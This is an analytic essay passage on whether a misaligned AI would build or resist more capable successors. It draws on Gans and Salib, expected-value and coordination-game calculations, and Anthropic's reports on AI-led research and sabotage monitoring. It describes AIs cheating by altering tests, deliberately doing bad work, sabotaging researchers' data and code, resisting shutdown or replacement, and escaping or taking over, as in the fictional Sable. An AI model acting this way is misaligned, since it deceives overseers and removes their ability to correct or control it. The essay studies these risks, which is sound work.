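Critics of the post said it assumed the hardest part, an AI that people can already trust to do research. One pointed out that Anthropic's AI model Claude still cheated on programming tasks that took an hour. Programmers can often detect such cheating automatically, for instance by checking whether the model has altered the tests, but it is much harder to tell whether a proposed change to an AI makes it more obedient or only better at avoiding supervision. The post's author answered that each AI would supervise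 one only slightly more capable than itself, so people would need to align only the first AI, which did not have to be much smarter than they were.

Small steps help only if errors do not accumulate. If each successor has a 99% chance of keeping its maker's goal, the goal has a 90% chance of surviving ten steps but only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. The post's author hopes that errors will shrink instead, because an AI that follows instructions fairly well can help build one that follows them better. This is most plausible if whoever gives the instructions remains in charge and can say when something has gone wrong. A paperclip AI could do this for its first few successors, but eventually it would have to supervise AIs far more capable than itself or trust their predecessors to supervise them. If one successor came to value casting over bending, it would build the next one to cast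 as well.

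## Whether the danger would stop it from trying

An AI that cannot be sure of a successor's loyalty might build it anyway. Gans assumed in his Digitopoly post that the AI would insist on certainty. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short post from 2023, makes a similar assumption about an AI that is about as intelligent as a person. This AI knows that alignment is hard, so it does not improve itself unless it can guarantee that the improved version would share its goals. The post concludes that a misaligned AI could not improve itself rapidly unless it could also solve the alignment problem.

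People often act without a guarantee of success, and it is not obvious why an AI would insist on one. A reader of Gans's VoxEU column made this objection in 2018. A paperclip AI that doesn't change might make a few paperclips in a factory, but a successor that kept its goal could make an astronomical number. The reader argued that if the AI values every paperclip equally, it will build the successor even if the attempt will probably fail.

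### The size of the gamble

Suppose the AI can safely make 10⁶ paperclips on its own. If it builds a successor, it gets 10²⁰ paperclips with probability p and none otherwise. An AI that values every paperclip equally compares p × 10²⁰ with 10⁶, so it builds the successor if p is greater than 10⁻¹⁴, or one in a hundred trillion.

Gans's Proposition 3 covers the case where the AI has no chance of success (p = 0), and there it refuses to build the successor no matter how it values paperclips. If there is some chance of success, its choice depends on how much it cares about very large numbers of paperclips.

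Suppose instead that the AI values x paperclips at x/(x + 10⁶), which approaches 1 as x grows. A million paperclips are then worth 1/2 and 10²⁰ are worth almost exactly 1, so the AI builds the successor only if p is greater than about 1/2. This AI always wants more paperclips, as Gans assumes, but it is far more cautious.

The choice also depends on what will happen to the AI if it does nothing. If it has only a 20% chance of escaping shutdown, and makes no paperclips if shut down, doing nothing becomes worth a fifth as much. The cautious AI will then build a successor even if the successor has little more than a 1 in 10 chance of working.

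| Value the AI puts on x paperclips | Builds if p is greater than | Same, with a 20% chance of escaping shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| √x | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| x/(x + 10⁶) | about 1/2 | about 1/10 |

Here p has to cover everything that could go wrong, including the chance that people notice the attempt and stop it.

An AI may well expect people to shut it down. Salib points out that developers will probably stop paying to run an old model once they have a better one. Some commenters on his argument said they would take the risk in the AI's place. One said they would create a much more capable "child" with only a rough, unverifiable version of their values if the alternative was the destruction of everything they cared about.

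The 2018 reader gave another reason for a paperclip AI to take more risks than a person would. Someone who has a promising but uncertain solution to the alignment problem can ask others to check it, or wait for them to finish it, because people have roughly similar values. A paperclip AI can't rely on others in this way, because nobody else is going to build a superintelligence devoted to paperclips.

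But the AI could also wait and work on the alignment problem itself. Suppose a successor built now has a 10% chance of keeping its goal, and ten years of research would raise this to 60%. An AI that values every paperclip equally loses very little by starting ten years later, so it should wait if the chance of being shut down in the meantime is below about 16% a year. This is a better argument for restraint than Gans's, since it applies even to an AI that would otherwise accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. However, the restraint is temporary, and an AI that expects its developer to replace it next year has little reason to wait.

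### Seeing the danger in time

Salib also predicts a pause of this kind. He argues that an AI's behaviour will depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see that an improved AI might threaten it, and to align an improved AI with its own goals. He first rates how dangerous each of the six possible orders would be to people, treating all six as equally plausible.

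| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Holds back until it can align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Holds back until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
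| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

The fourth and fifth orders seem to deserve the same rating. In both, the AI can already align a successor by the time it can build one, so it never has a reason to hold back. Salib rates the fourth low because the AI has to solve both problems before it has improved at all, but that is also true of the fifth.

This matters less because Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely. To see the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals, and that a more capable system might have different goals and be better at achieving them. He argues that an AI needs the same understanding to improve itself deliberately, along with enough skill in machine learning to go beyond the best existing research. He expects alignment to come last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with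 the right goals, so anyone trying to build an aligned AI would probably find several ways to build a misaligned one first.

He finds the same order in people's abilities. Most can understand the argument that AI is dangerous, a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. In 2024, he noted that the language model GPT-4 could explain the danger, including the danger that one AI poses to another, but did not seem very good at machine-learning research.

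Salib also argues that most of the other orders would be good news if they were likely. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people should solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. If alignment were easier than seeing the risk, it would have to happen without anyone trying, perhaps because any sufficiently intelligent mind comes to accept the same moral principles. People would then be safe if those principles matched human values. The exception is the first order, in which improvement comes before an understanding of the risk. He rates a world where that order is likely as moderately or highly dangerous.

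From this he predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". The AIs will understand the danger but be unable to remove it. People and AIs will then face alignment problems of similar difficulty, and people will have a chance to solve theirs first.

Some commenters doubted that an AI needs to understand itself before it can improve itself. An AI with enough computing power could try thousands of changes to its training program, keep whichever ones raised its test scores, and repeat, without checking how they affected its goals. Salib replies that improvement by luck or outside selection would be less reliable than deliberate research. But it might not have to be reliable, because one big success could produce a system that was better at finding the next one.

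His rating of the first order also depends on how long the AI takes to see the risk. If it improves itself for two years before it understands the danger, as one commenter suggested, it may already be too powerful for people to control by the time it pauses.

A larger problem is that an AI can understand a risk without acting on it. GPT-4 could explain why a more capable AI might threaten an existing one, but this did not show that it had goals it wanted to protect. Salib's prediction depends on AIs caring about their present goals and believing a successor would probably abandon them. The first AIs to improve themselves might be the ones that don't care whether their goals survive.

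### Rival AIs

An AI that would prefer nobody to build a successor might still build one because it expected a rival to do so first. One commenter on the 2023 post noted that people already race for this reason to build systems they may be unable to control. The commenter added that AIs, like people, would be under pressure to believe their alignment methods were good enough. The reply was that people race partly because they disagree about whether the danger is real, and that more capable AIs should be able to settle the question.

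But agreeing about the danger is not enough, since each AI also has to trust the others. Salib suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers not to build a successor as long as the other doesn't either. That is somewhat easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building one whatever the other does.

For example, suppose an AI scores 3 if nobody builds a successor, 2 if it alone builds one, 1 if it and a rival both build, and 0 if it holds back and a rival builds. With one rival, it should hold back if it thinks there is a more than 50% chance that the rival will too. With ten rivals, it needs to think there is a more than 50% chance that all ten will hold back. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 93% likely to do so.

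Coordinating restraint is therefore easier when few AIs can improve themselves, and Salib expects there to be few at first. He estimates that several dozen human-run laboratories can make new breakthroughs in machine learning, whereas the first AI able to improve itself will have no others to coordinate with. Later AIs might reassure each other by revealing their code. If two AIs were exact copies, each could also predict the other's decision from its own.

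Copies of one company's model might manage this, but it would not help them predict another company's model. Revealing code would also require the other AI to understand it, as Salib acknowledges in a footnote. If an AI's learned goals are as unreadable as he argues, a rival AI cannot read them either, and so cannot use them to check a promise.

### Successors that people build

Salib also expects that people would keep making more capable AIs even if the first few agreed not to improve themselves. Developers might build a superintelligent AI directly, or make so many AIs capable of self-improvement that any agreement among them would break down.

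He suggests that the AIs might then try to stop people. They could corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code, damage their hardware or fake results that lead to dead ends. This sabotage might keep people from building a superintelligence that would destroy them. But AIs that could do it secretly would already be beyond their developers' control, and people would be relying on them to use that freedom only to slow down research.

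So far, AI is speeding up research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while people supervise, according to IT之家 (2026) in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

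To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did. The exact percentage depends on those ratings, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain by rating errors alone.

The independent evaluator METR then examined whether this was making research faster, using internal performance data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times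 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the estimate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he also listed ways this could be wrong.

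This is the opposite of a plateau, but it doesn't refute Salib, who predicted what would happen if AIs could decide for themselves. Anthropic's staff decide whether to build the next model, and Claude works on the parts they give it. Claude may also not expect its successor to work against any of its goals. The evidence does show that AIs can do much of the work of building their successors without the restraint that Gans and Salib describe.

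AI may also be taking over some of the smaller decisions. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next experiment doesn't let an AI decide whether to have a successor.

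If an AI did object, it could refuse openly or do the work badly on purpose. Its developer could respond to a refusal by retraining it or using another model. Deliberately bad work is harder to deal with, because it can look like an honest mistake.

Developers assess their models for sabotage. Anthropic concluded in 2025 that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). That assessment covered sabotage in general, and a model that behaves well in most work could still act differently when working on its own replacement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low, but thought those models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning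 threshold.

Anthropic also monitors its models as they work. In August 2026, its system blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion actions by AI agents, or about one in 47,000. Other software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passed the 50 or so most serious to people. A blocked action might be an attempt at sabotage or just a careless command, so these numbers are weak evidence of whether any model was trying to hold back its successor.

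Low rates of sabotage are mixed news for Gans and Salib's argument. They suggest that developers have more control over their models, but also that the models will not stop developers from building something dangerous. An AI that secretly held back research on its successor would be doing what Salib hopes for, but it would fail a safety test that detected this.

The developers themselves see the danger and continue. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was least certain whether alignment could be solved if AI fully took over its own development, and feared that rare failures could accumulate until people lost control. The company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, but it was still building more capable models. An AI with competitors of its own might also understand the risk and go ahead.

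### Taking over without a successor

An AI that never built a successor could still be dangerous. Salib accepts that AIs might hack computers, deceive people and control weapons without improving themselves. He also notes that if people ran millions of human-level AIs and let them coordinate freely, the AIs' combined work could amount to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their fictional AI, Sable, becomes dangerous before it has solved its own alignment problem. It escapes from the company that built it and later releases an engineered virus. Like the AIs that Gans and Salib describe, Sable worries about a more capable successor, but it can do enormous harm with the abilities it already has.

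Sable gains power without a specialist, so Proposition 3 does not apply to it. But Sable is fictional, so its success does not show that a real AI could acquire power so easily. People might catch the real AI copying itself, or its virus might not work.

But fear of a successor could make an AI like Sable more dangerous to people. If it expects its developer to replace it with a more capable AI that has different goals, it can't protect itself just by refusing to build that AI. It also has to stop people before they finish building one.
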